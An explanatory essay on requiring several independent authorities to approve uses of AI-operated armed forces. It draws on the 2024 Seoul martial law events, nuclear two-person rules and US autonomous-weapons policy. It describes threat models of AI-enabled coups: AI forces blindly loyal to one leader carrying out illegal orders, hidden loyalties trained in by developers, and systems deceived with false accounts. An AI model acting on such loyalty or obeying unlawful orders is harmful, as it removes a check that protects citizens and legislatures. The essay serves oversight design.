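# Multi-party authorization for AI-operated armed forces

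## What joint approval of AI forces means and what it is modelled on

Multi-party authorization requires two or more separate parties to approve an act before it can go ahead. Banks use it for large transfers, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, where two officers have to act together before a launch crew can fire a missile. Applied to AI, one person's order would not be enough to set armed machines to certain tasks, such as moving against the country's own parliament. No government has announced an AI force with this rule, so the evidence on how joint approval works in practice comes mostly from nuclear weapons and cryptography. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists multi-party authorization among possible rules for autonomous weapons but does not develop it.

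AI forces are armed units in which AI systems, instead of soldiers, carry out the movement, the targeting or the use of weapons. Any one of these is enough, so the definition includes a drone that a pilot steers but whose software picks the target. A program that only gives officers a list of suggestions doesn't qualify. Some real cases are already borderline. Forethought mentions reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assisted with targeting during the US military engagement with Iran. Whether that would count depends on whether officers or software selected the targets.

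A keyholder is a person or body whose approval the mechanism counts, such as a colonel with a metal key or a parliamentary committee that votes and then signs electronically. Separate authorities are keyholders whom no single person can appoint, dismiss, instruct or impersonate. If a president needs the signatures of the defence minister and the chief of staff, but can dismiss both and appoint replacements who will sign, then the two are keyholders but not separate authorities. The definition includes impersonation because a lock checks codes and signatures, and accepts the committee's code from anyone who has it.

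### Dividing decisions and sharing them

The political model is the US Constitution, which is much older than the locks and splits military power among Congress, the president and the states. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy and to make the rules that govern both. It also bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, so a standing army lapses unless Congress keeps renewing its funding. Article II makes the president commander in chief. All three share control of the militia, the citizen force from which today's National Guard descends. Congress organises and arms it and provides for calling it out, the president commands it when it is in federal service, and the states appoint its officers.

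Nearly all of this gives different decisions to different bodies. Congress decides whether there is an army and what it may spend, while the president decides where it goes from day to day. Generals do not wait for Congress to countersign the president's orders. If Congress objects, its remedies (refusing money, changing the law, impeachment) take weeks or months.

Key schemes require several bodies to consent to the same decision before it is carried out. The Constitution also requires this for a few decisions. The House and the Senate must both pass a declaration of war, a treaty needs the approval of the president and two-thirds of the senators present, and senior officers must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Constitution does not require joint consent for commanding forces in the field, which is one reason to doubt that key schemes and a constitution serve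 the same function.

Requiring parties to share a decision, instead of dividing decisions between them, changes what happens when they disagree. The army can still fight while Congress and the president argue over a campaign, but an order that needs two keyholders can't be carried out unless both approve. This requirement is meant to stop bad orders. Its serious drawback is that it also stops sound ones when a keyholder is asleep, dead or holding out for a concession.

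Dividing decisions leaves a gap between an unlawful order and its remedy. In practice, the people needed to carry out orders have filled that gap. Seizing a parliament, for example, takes pilots, drivers, infantry and legal advisers, and some of them may hesitate or refuse.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea is the best recent evidence of how well that works. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, at odds with an opposition-controlled legislature, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Constitutional Court later concluded that he had meant to overcome the legislature by military force, according to the judge Hong's summary of its reasoning in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The decree lasted about six hours. It ended after a quorum of lawmakers got through the military blockade and voted unanimously to lift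 it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

South Korean law already required more than one person to take part in such a decision. The Cabinet has to deliberate on a declaration of martial law, the prime minister and the ministers concerned have to countersign it, and the president has to notify the Assembly without delay. According to the Constitutional Court's spoken verdict, translated in Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025), Yoon briefly told ministers his purpose just beforehand, gave them no chance to state their views, declared martial law without the countersignatures and did not promptly notify the Assembly. The troops moved anyway. Nobody in the chain of command had to see the signatures before acting, so the rule had no mechanism to enforce it before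 troops moved. Even if the ministers had signed, their signatures would have been weak evidence of independent approval, because the president appoints them. The Assembly was a separate authority and had a constitutional right to demand an end to martial law, but it could use that right only after the declaration and only if enough members reached the chamber.

They reached it partly because officers were slow. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), by a law professor at Seoul National University, gives the fullest account of the officers' conduct. The helicopters carrying troops needed clearance to cross the capital's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, beginning at 22:46, because the callers would not say clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, about 40 minutes late by Won's estimate, and the Assembly voted at 01:02.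 The legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that the order it had received was illegal, and that corps sent no troops, though others did. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but would not help to arrest its members.

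The best-known refusal is also the most disputed. Three days after the declaration, Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, said that he had defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out of the building. BNN Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) noted that he had sent troops there. He said the order was "clearly illegal" and that those who carried it out would be held legally responsible, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). In February 2025 he testified that the president had given him the order directly, The Korea Times (2025) reported. But one of his brigade commanders, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, gave a different account. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, Lee said that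 Kwak had phoned him between 00:50 and 01:00, minutes before the vote, and passed on the president's instruction to break down the door and pull the lawmakers out.

On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five of the commanders over the insurrection and sentenced them to between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak received nine years. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (최, 2026) reports that the court found he had taken the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to stop the vote, but reduced his sentence because he had cooperated with investigators. A month earlier the same court had sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, a special forces commander, to 12 years. Prosecutors had accused him of leading the troops who broke the Assembly's windows and shut off its power, according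 to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026). Higher courts may revise these first-instance rulings.

Cho Sung-hyun, the colonel who told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, now faces trial, although Won counts him among the heroes of the night. A second team of special prosecutors says that he ordered his men towards the Assembly with batons and blank ammunition, and denies that he refused any order. His lawyers say he held the troops at the bridge to avoid a clash. An earlier special prosecutor had accepted much the same view and declined to charge him, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

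Forethought's summary that various commanders refused orders and probably prevented a greater catastrophe gives the commanders too much credit. It fits the people below them better. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively. According to 최, the criminal court gave nearly the same explanation for why one command's troops at the scene used no direct force, but the court also noted that their commander had told them to go unarmed and that the martial law commander had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. A great many people obstructed the plan by acting slowly, and few of them openly disobeyed.

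Nobody had designed this check. Colonel Kim, who controlled airspace, asked a routine question about a flight. The check was also incomplete, since soldiers did enter the election commission, where they took staff members' phones and photographed its computer systems. It also relied on human officers' fear of prosecution, which drones don't have.

### What automation could remove

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the observation that even dictators depend on other people to staff their armies, and must earn and keep those people's loyalty. AI systems that replace soldiers could instead be loyal to a single leader. This would remove human reluctance to follow illegal orders, which they call a crucial check on power throughout history.

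In one scenario, officials rush to buy AI-controlled robots because of tension with a rival power, with no plan for a coup. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. Because of this omission, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

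Davidson and colleagues limit their argument to AI that is far more capable than the systems of April 2025 and can control robots that fully replace human soldiers. The argument also requires that militaries deploy such systems. They expect strong pressure to make military AI obey the law, so they treat blind loyalty as a risk rather than the default.

A drone fleet that still needs human mechanics, armourers and controllers keeps some of the friction seen in Seoul, though a mechanic who fuels an aircraft usually knows less about its mission than the crew would have. But Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The danger could therefore arise well before full automation, once the automated part of the army is large enough to take a capital and the rest cannot or will not stop it.

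Joint approval gives the power to refuse orders to people whom the commander does not control. Another option is to train the AI systems themselves to refuse. Forethought describes one such proposal, law-following AI, under which developers would train government systems to obey the law and not merely instructions. This would help if it worked, but Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool, because someone can feed them false accounts of recent events or train them on false claims. The person giving the orders might also control the training. A state could adopt joint approval alongside law-following AI.

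### An invented case

Suppose a state has 6,000 armed drones operated by AI. In wartime, they carry out up to 2,000 engagements a day, each being one use of weapons against one target. The state's legislators are considering a law that would name three keyholders: the head of government, a committee of the legislature and a court.

Suppose first that human crews flew the drones, and that an attack on the legislature needed 300 people. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 would obey is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. This calculation overstates the protection that human crews provide, because one refusal among 300 seldom stops an operation and people do not decide independently. Colonel Cho's lawyers say that he took the events of that night for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, and a story of that kind can mislead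 a whole unit at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one error, deception or pressure defeats several checks together.

If copies of one AI model fly the same drones on the same instructions, they will tend to respond alike, so the 300 separate decisions become close to a single one. If the chance of refusal is still 1 in 100, the attack goes ahead 99 times in 100. The proposed law would put people back into the decision, but at most three institutions would hold a key, and one of those is the head of government, the person most likely to have given the order. Almost all the protection would therefore depend on the committee and the court. Because so few institutions could refuse, each refusal has to count for far more than a conscript's, which is why the definition of separate authorities is so strict.

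The case also involves two thousand engagements a day, an average of one every 43 seconds. No committee or court can deliberate that quickly, so the law cannot sensibly require the keyholders to approve every shot.

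## Deciding which acts need joint approval

If the keyholders cannot approve every shot, the law has to say which decisions need their approval, because someone else can make any other decision alone. The law could require their approval for missions, for any armed use of the drones at home, for the number of drones under one commander, or for changes to the software.

### What the proposals specify

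Davidson and colleagues go furthest, proposing command structures in which no single individual can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They suggest two ways to do this. The first keeps the ordinary hierarchy, with junior officers each commanding a small group of weapons, so that a general can direct a large force only through them. The second lets a large force take orders as a block, but several high-ranking people must approve an order before it takes effect. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

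The hierarchy brings back some of the friction seen in Seoul, since each officer can refuse on behalf of a small group, but the general can still proceed with the groups whose officers agree. Where several people must approve the order itself, one refusal can block the entire order.

Davidson and colleagues call these ideas preliminary and leave most of the design open. They do not say how many people must approve, who appoints them, which orders need approval or how many weapons would be enough for a coup. Nor do they require the approvers to be separate authorities. It also needs to be settled whether a court must sign an order or may only veto it. An order that needs a signature waits until the judges sign, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead unless the judges hear of it and act in time. They may have little time, since in Seoul the helicopters landed 73 minutes after the president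 declared martial law.

Forethought's 2026 post mentions multi-party authorization only in passing, alongside three other measures: technical guardrails against abuse, a limit on the autonomous force that any one human can command (the post gives no figure), and geofencing, or software that disables a weapon on the wrong side of a mapped boundary. These measures are meant to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. According to the post, only a Defense Department directive governs such weapons in the United States, and the government could rescind it at any time.

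Congress has started to address that weakness. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the existing weapons review into statute and require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to record how systems selected targets, and log failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. None of the provisions the Association describes would require a commander to get a second authority's consent to an operation. Several Democrats had introduced rival bills in the preceding weeks. Those bills, and whatever became of the committee's draft, are worth checking for wording that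 a joint-approval rule could build on.

### What the United States requires now

In current US practice, several officials must approve an autonomous weapon, but they do not approve its use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

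Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense alone can also waive most of the review (Breaking Defense 2023), and "urgent military need" is one of the permitted grounds (Human Rights Watch 2023). In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either none had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers.

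All the approvers belong to the same department, and the president can remove any of them. The working group that advises them also consists entirely of Pentagon offices (DefenseScoop, 2023). A fleet could pass both reviews, and its commander could then order it to surround a parliament without asking the reviewers again.

The text of the directive may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update it. A drafter should confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but not for approval from outside that chain. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, which seems to rule out giving a manufacturer a key, at least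 without the government's agreement. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rushed update. His letter was a request for information, since the directive did not give Congress the power to withhold approval.

The military's targeting doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. The Pentagon did not publish its April 2026 revision, but Bloomberg reporters read it and described it in a story carried by NDTV. In current systems, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is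 always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if that is so, the human in the loop belongs to the chain of command, and the reported passages mention no second authority.

A joint-approval rule might one day apply to the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command. At the start of December the command still had no permanent commander. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon planned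 to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

Creating a unified combatant command takes an act of Congress, which gives the legislature a partial check. According to the planners' memo, the secretary can delegate the authorities already available if Congress does not act. Withholding the command's full legal status would therefore not necessarily prevent the secretary from assembling much of its substance. Nothing in the directive, the reported doctrine or the plans for the new command requires anyone outside the executive to approve an operation.

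### Sorting the acts

Joint approval suits acts that are rare, can wait a few hours and are hard to undo. Single engagements are neither rare nor able to wait. If two people each spent 3 minutes on each of the 2,000 engagements in the invented case, the work would take 200 person-hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. An army could find 25 people, but each would have to judge 160 targets a shift, many targets would move before they were approved, and bursts of fighting would overwhelm a staff sized for the average day. The work would also fall to officers on duty, so even where two operators are worth having for some strikes, they would be a check inside the army.

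A mission is a more manageable unit. The keyholders can approve it by signing a mandate, an order that permits the mission but limits it to a stated area, period, class of targets and amount of force. Suppose the state has 12 missions under way and each mandate lasts a day. If each of the three keyholders spends an hour on each mandate, they will spend a total of 36 person-hours a day.

That figure makes the scheme look better than it is, because it counts a committee and a court as one person each. If the committee has nine members, the court sits with three judges and everyone attends, 13 people each spend 12 hours a day on mandates, for a total of 156 person-hours. This removes most of the saving and leaves the head of government little time for anything else. If mandates lasted three days, there would be four a day, taking each participant four hours, but the keyholders would review each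 mission only a third as often. A state at war would probably need longer mandates, a small standing committee and a deputy for the head of government.

Joint approval is most justified for armed deployment at home, which a coup requires and a lawful government seldom needs. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a stricter rule: fully autonomous weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens, and the human army alone would deal with a human insurrection. The weapons could still operate at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. A ban is easier to state than an approval procedure, and it leaves no keyholder to bully. But a leader who wants to use the weapons against protesters can call them foreign agents, so the decision that an invasion is under way would itself need joint approval.

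Geofencing could enforce either rule, within limits. The drones are based at home, so the software would have to let them fly over home territory while keeping their weapons locked. An enemy can feed a drone false position signals. Anyone who can redraw the map can remove the protection, so the law should treat a change to the map as a change to the software.

Massing force needs joint approval because a leader could assemble an army from small, innocent-looking missions. Suppose the law requires joint approval only for missions with more than 250 drones. A commander could start ten missions with 200 each and have 2,000 drones in the air without joint approval. The limit has to apply to the total forces under one person's direction, and to the total within reach of the capital, across all missions. No general formula gives the right number. A few hundred drones might be enough to take a capital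 with one guard regiment, but far too few where several independent forces are ready to resist. Davidson and colleagues warn that general-purpose robots may be quickly converted to military use, so a count of official weapons can be too low.

Transfer of command is easy to overlook. If the law covers missions but not appointments, a head of government can place the fleet under a loyal officer or move it to an interior ministry that the law does not mention. Neither step involves force, and both can wait a day for approval. Replacing a commander killed in combat cannot wait, so the keyholders should approve a short list of successors along with each commander. The American planners' fallback was to delegate existing authorities, which shows how far an executive may be able to rearrange command without new legislation.

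Changes to the AI model or its standing instructions are rare, but they reach all 6,000 drones at once, and whoever controls them could use them to bypass joint approval altogether. Directive 3000.09 offers a useful test for which changes need approval. An approved weapon needs fresh approval before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original review. But whoever first judges a change has a good deal of room to decide what counts as "substantially" different, and a short change to an instruction can matter more than a large one to the navigation code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a newer Pentagon rule requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical software. That rule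 guards against careless code, but it protects less against a superior who wants the change, because the reviewers work for the same department. For AI forces, the safer default is to require joint approval for every change to the model or its instructions, while allowing one officer to restore the last approved version in an emergency.

Changing the list of keyholders should be at least as hard as carrying out the gravest act that needs joint approval. If a domestic deployment takes three approvals and replacing a keyholder takes one, a leader will replace the keyholder first. Waivers raise the same problem. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the department's 2026 policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses. A critic in the article objected that the officer could do so without independent review,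 notice to Congress or an expiry date. A joint-approval law should either allow no waivers or require the same signatures for a waiver as for the act itself.

### Starting and stopping

Most of these acts should need several approvals to start, but any one keyholder should be able to stop them. If stopping also took several approvals, a leader who was a keyholder could deceive the others into starting a mission and then keep it going by refusing to approve a stop. If each keyholder can stop a mission alone, the committee and the court can approve it on the evidence they have and withdraw if the drones later turn up somewhere else.

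The stop also has to work on an AI system that is misbehaving. Davidson and colleagues recommend a remote off-switch under human control, built from fixed code so that it does not depend on a neural network interpreting an order correctly. They propose it as a safeguard against systems whose makers have given them a hidden loyalty. It would work equally well against a commander who has given an unlawful order, as long as people outside the commander's control can use it.

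Letting any one keyholder halt the force can be very harmful in war, because an enemy who wants to ground the fleet has to bribe, threaten, deceive or impersonate only one of them. Adding keyholders therefore makes a wrongful stop easier, even as it makes a wrongful start harder. Suppose that each of three keyholders has a 1 in 100 chance per day of wrongly halting the force, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful stop over 30 days is then 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60 per cent. The 1 in 100 figure is invented and probably too high for a careful institution in an ordinary month, but an enemy would be working to raise the real chance.

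A stop can also kill people. Infantry may have advanced because drones were covering them, and a town may depend on drones to shoot down incoming missiles. Limits on the stop can reduce the damage:

- It applies to one mandate. Halting the whole fleet takes two keyholders.
- Drones already airborne break off and return. They do not simply shut down.
- Interception of incoming missiles and drones continues under a separate standing mandate.
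- Outside the country, a stop lapses after six hours unless a second keyholder confirms it.
- Inside the country, it lasts until all the keyholders agree to resume.

The six-hour limit prevents one compromised keyholder from ending a campaign, though six hours without air cover may still lose a battle. For operations within the country, a stop with no time limit is better because a plotter cannot wait it out, although even a six-hour stop would have covered the decisive period in Seoul, where the Assembly voted 2 hours and 35 minutes after the declaration of martial law. A commander could try to use the exemption for missile defence to pass off an attack as interception, so the standing mandate should allow fire only at objects in flight.

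People also die when approval is slow. In a September 2026 memo on getting counter-drone equipment to troops, the Pentagon treats delay as a danger in its own right. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a request that goes unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the equipment. Keyholders could follow similar rules with much shorter deadlines. A keyholder who refuses would have to sign a reason, and a named alternate would step in for one who doesn't answer in time. Silence should never count as consent, because a leader could then get approval by cutting the committee's telephone line.

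### A mandate field by field

The 12 daily mandates in the invented case would together allow 2,400 engagements, compared with the 2,000 expected. One of them might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Prevent enemy vehicles from crossing a river between two named bridges | Gives the keyholders something to judge the other fields against |
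| Area | A strip 20 km by 8 km, by coordinates, entirely outside the country | Keeps weapons locked everywhere else, including on the flight out and back |
| Targets | Tanks, armoured carriers and artillery; no buildings and no people on foot | Excludes crowds, parliaments and homes |
| Force | At most 250 drones and 200 engagements, with one named type of munition | Caps the damage from error or abuse |
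| Period | 06:00 to 06:00 the next day, with no automatic renewal | Ends the permission even if nobody can send a stop |
| Commander | One named officer and two named successors | Prevents an unapproved transfer of command |
| Software | Digital fingerprint of the approved model and its instructions | Makes the mandate useless to an altered system |
| Lost contact | No new engagement after 10 minutes without a valid signal; return by a fixed route | Limits how long a stop can fail to arrive |
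| Stop | Any one keyholder | Lets consent lapse |
| Approval | Signatures of the head of government, the committee and the court | Proves to the drone that the required keyholders agreed |

Each drone would check the signatures before unlocking its weapons. Cryptography can combine them into one signature that the drone verifies in a single step. The drone would then compare every proposed engagement with the authorized area, target class, number of engagements and time window. Ordinary fixed code can check the coordinates and the time, but only the AI can judge from the camera image whether a target is a tank. The engagement count needs a shared tally, because 250 drones that each track only their own total could together exceed a limit of 200. When drones lose contact with one another, each needs its own small allowance of engagements.

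Setting an expiry time on each approval is important because jamming can block a stop order. Expiry needs only a clock on the drone, although that clock must resist tampering. A short approval period therefore protects against a lost link as well as a change of mind by the approvers.

The lost-contact rule sets how long drones may continue without a link. Directive 3000.09 requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator. A drone without a link cannot ask, so it must end the engagement. But if every drone goes home as soon as it loses its signal, an enemy can clear the sky by jamming. The longer drones may continue alone, the less jamming achieves, but the more shots they can fire after a stop order that never reaches them. Each mandate covers about 167 engagements a day, or seven an hour. A 10-minute grace period would allow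 roughly one engagement after an undelivered stop order, and letting drones continue until the mandate expires could allow all 167. A state might reasonably choose an hour against an enemy that jams heavily, accepting about seven such engagements, but the period should be zero at home.

Even a mandate this tight leaves the AI many decisions. It chooses which vehicles to attack and in what order, how many drones to send, and when to fire. It judges whether a vehicle is an armoured carrier or a farm lorry with metal sheets on its sides, whether the crew is trying to surrender, and whether a family sheltering nearby makes an otherwise lawful attack excessive. The keyholders see none of the 167 cases before they happen. If a drone mistakes the lorry for a carrier and attacks it, the attack is still within the mandate, and the mandate's three signatures are still valid.

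## Requiring two people at the point of action

A state could require two people to approve the AI's choice before a weapon is fired, to catch mistakes like the attack on the lorry. US nuclear forces follow a two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to be present and act together for work ranging from maintenance to launch. The rule is mainly meant to stop one person from misusing or damaging a weapon. It gives less protection against a bad recommendation that both people believe.

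### The rule in US nuclear forces

The U.S. Air Force (2020) sets five conditions for joining a two-person team. Each member must be certified as personally reliable, know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed the training and be assigned to that task. A trustworthy guard who knows nothing about wiring therefore can't be the second person for an electrician, because he couldn't tell a repair from sabotage. The training includes a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80 per cent, and members take a refresher every 15 months.

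A team member who sees a wrong act must stop it at once and report it. Military personnel who neglect these duties break military law. The Air Force marks out no-lone zones around weapons and critical components, which nobody may occupy alone. Anyone not qualified for a team may enter only for a specific task, with a qualified pair as escort. The guard at the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside, and two people with only interim certificates cannot form a pair. Briefly losing sight of a colleague does not break the rules if the colleague had no chance to do harm.

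Once selected, members must report medical or other problems that could affect their reliability, and tell a supervisor about colleagues who seem unreliable. The Air Force also excludes anyone with Sigma 14 access from teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information on how someone could defeat a weapon's controls. An AI force could likewise keep the engineers who can alter its drones' software off the teams that arm the drones.

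### A Minuteman launch order

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a launch order reaches the crews of the Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile. The duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card. The command centre then sends the chosen attack option and its unlock code directly to the launch crews.

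Each missile crew consists of two officers in a launch control centre. They unlock their safes and compare the codes inside with the code they have received. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers must authenticate the order before they send any command to enable or launch a missile. One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake whenever the authentication materials are out of their locked container.

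If the codes match, the crew enters the targets and turns two keys. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule* from The President and the Bomb. Blair and colleagues say arming, targeting and firing takes two to seven minutes.

Ten officers, two in each of five centres, control a squadron of 50 missiles. When both officers in a centre turn their keys, that counts as one vote, and Blair and colleagues note that two votes are enough to launch. Four of the ten officers can therefore fire the missiles if they have the codes.

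A launch command from only one centre starts a timer, which the Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that the other centres can notice the command and cancel it. Normally at least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start inhibiting it immediately. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, the rules require someone to lock that missile in a safe position by hand.

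With the timer, silence eventually counts as consent. That probably makes sense for missiles that have to remain usable after an attack has destroyed most of the launch centres, but not for AI forces at home, where a plotter could cut off the other keyholders. The rule about locking the missile is a better model. It would keep a drone's weapons locked unless a second site, outside the commander's control, could send the drone a stop order.

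The Air Force has also planned for the loss of the second centre. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew normally has to clear the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code for inhibiting, so it can stop a launch but not start one. At high alert the launch codes can be restored, but only with two full crews in the centre, and both crews have to authenticate an order. Launching still takes four people, but they are less independent than crews in two centres because they share a room and read the same incoming message.

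### What the crew does not judge

In these steps, the officers verify that the order is authentic but do not judge whether the launch is wise. The procedure therefore stops a rogue officer or a forged message, but not a reckless order from the president. The two officers also belong to the same hierarchy, and their commander decides who may serve on a team, so they each hold a key but are not separate authorities.

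At the top of the chain of command, the US president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2019), a historian, traces the written policy to 1948 in *NC3 Decision Making*. The secretary of defense mainly advises, and a determined president could bypass him. Some people expect a senior officer, such as the head of Strategic Command, to refuse an insane order. Wellerstein was not reassured by Senate testimony in 2017, which seemed to him to show that the military had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on such an order.

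Wellerstein sets out two main arguments for keeping one decision-maker: missiles may arrive before a group can confer, and an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of the people who must consent. Both arguments carry some weight for missile defence, where AI forces would also have only minutes, but little for sending armed drones into the capital, which can usually wait.

Copying the Minuteman procedure would add little to the mandate scheme, because two officers who only confirm that the codes match would repeat the drones' own check of the signatures. Requiring two officers would still make it harder for one saboteur to launch the fleet. But if the state wants the officers to catch bad orders or bad targets, it has to let them refuse an order on its merits and give them enough information to know when they should.

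### Does a second person catch errors?

Some of the best measurements of two-person rules come from hospitals, because many require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

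Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then carried out a much larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, in a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find the errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. For 3,296 of these, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. Only 36 doses got an independent check, in which the second nurse worked without such information. The other 231 got an incomplete check or none.

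When the hospital required double-checking, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with either a useful reduction or a small increase. When nurses chose to double-check without being required to, the odds were 0.71 times as high, a statistically significant reduction. Nurses may check more carefully when they have doubts of their own, but the doses they chose to check may also have differed from the rest. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

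Thirty-six cases are far too few to show whether independent checks fail, but the finding does suggest that a rule requiring two people will mostly produce primed checks unless the procedure keeps the two apart. An independent check takes more effort because the second person has to redo the work instead of agreeing with an answer, so tired and busy people will tend to drift towards primed checks.

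For a mandate, each keyholder should get the request and the evidence but not the other keyholders' decisions or reasons. Each would record a decision, and the system would then reveal all the decisions at once. A committee that already knows the head of government and the court have signed is in much the same position as the second nurse who has heard the dose. Keyholders could discuss a disagreement afterwards, as long as the record keeps their first decisions.

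Separating the two people does not stop each from relying on the other to stay alert. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to nuclear sites can make the sites less secure, partly because of this reliance. Suppose one officer working alone catches 90 per cent of bad orders. If a second officer joins and each relaxes until he catches only 60 per cent, then even if their mistakes are independent, the pair will catch 84 per cent, fewer than the first officer caught alone. Sagan also noted that any extra guard might be a traitor. The two-person rule gives some protection against this, because a traitor still needs a partner or a careless colleague.

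The US Air Force had a serious failure of this kind in August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing of a B-52 bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. The crews who collected, moved and loaded the missiles all missed the mistake, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which did carry dummies. The aircraft flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that nuclear weapons were missing.

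Many people could have stopped the flight from Minot. But they shared a false belief about what the missiles were, and each group could assume that an earlier one had checked. A second person at each stage would have helped only by inspecting the warheads instead of relying on that assumption.

### Two officers and one recommendation

AI makes both officers more likely to share a false belief, because they may get their information about the target from the same system. Suppose that before a campaign an AI system recommends 1,000 fixed targets, such as bridges and headquarters, and that 20 of them are wrong. A careful officer looking at the screen could spot ten of the errors. The other ten are hidden because the system displays an old record as current. An officer who catches 80 per cent of the visible errors will find eight of the 20 errors and miss 12.

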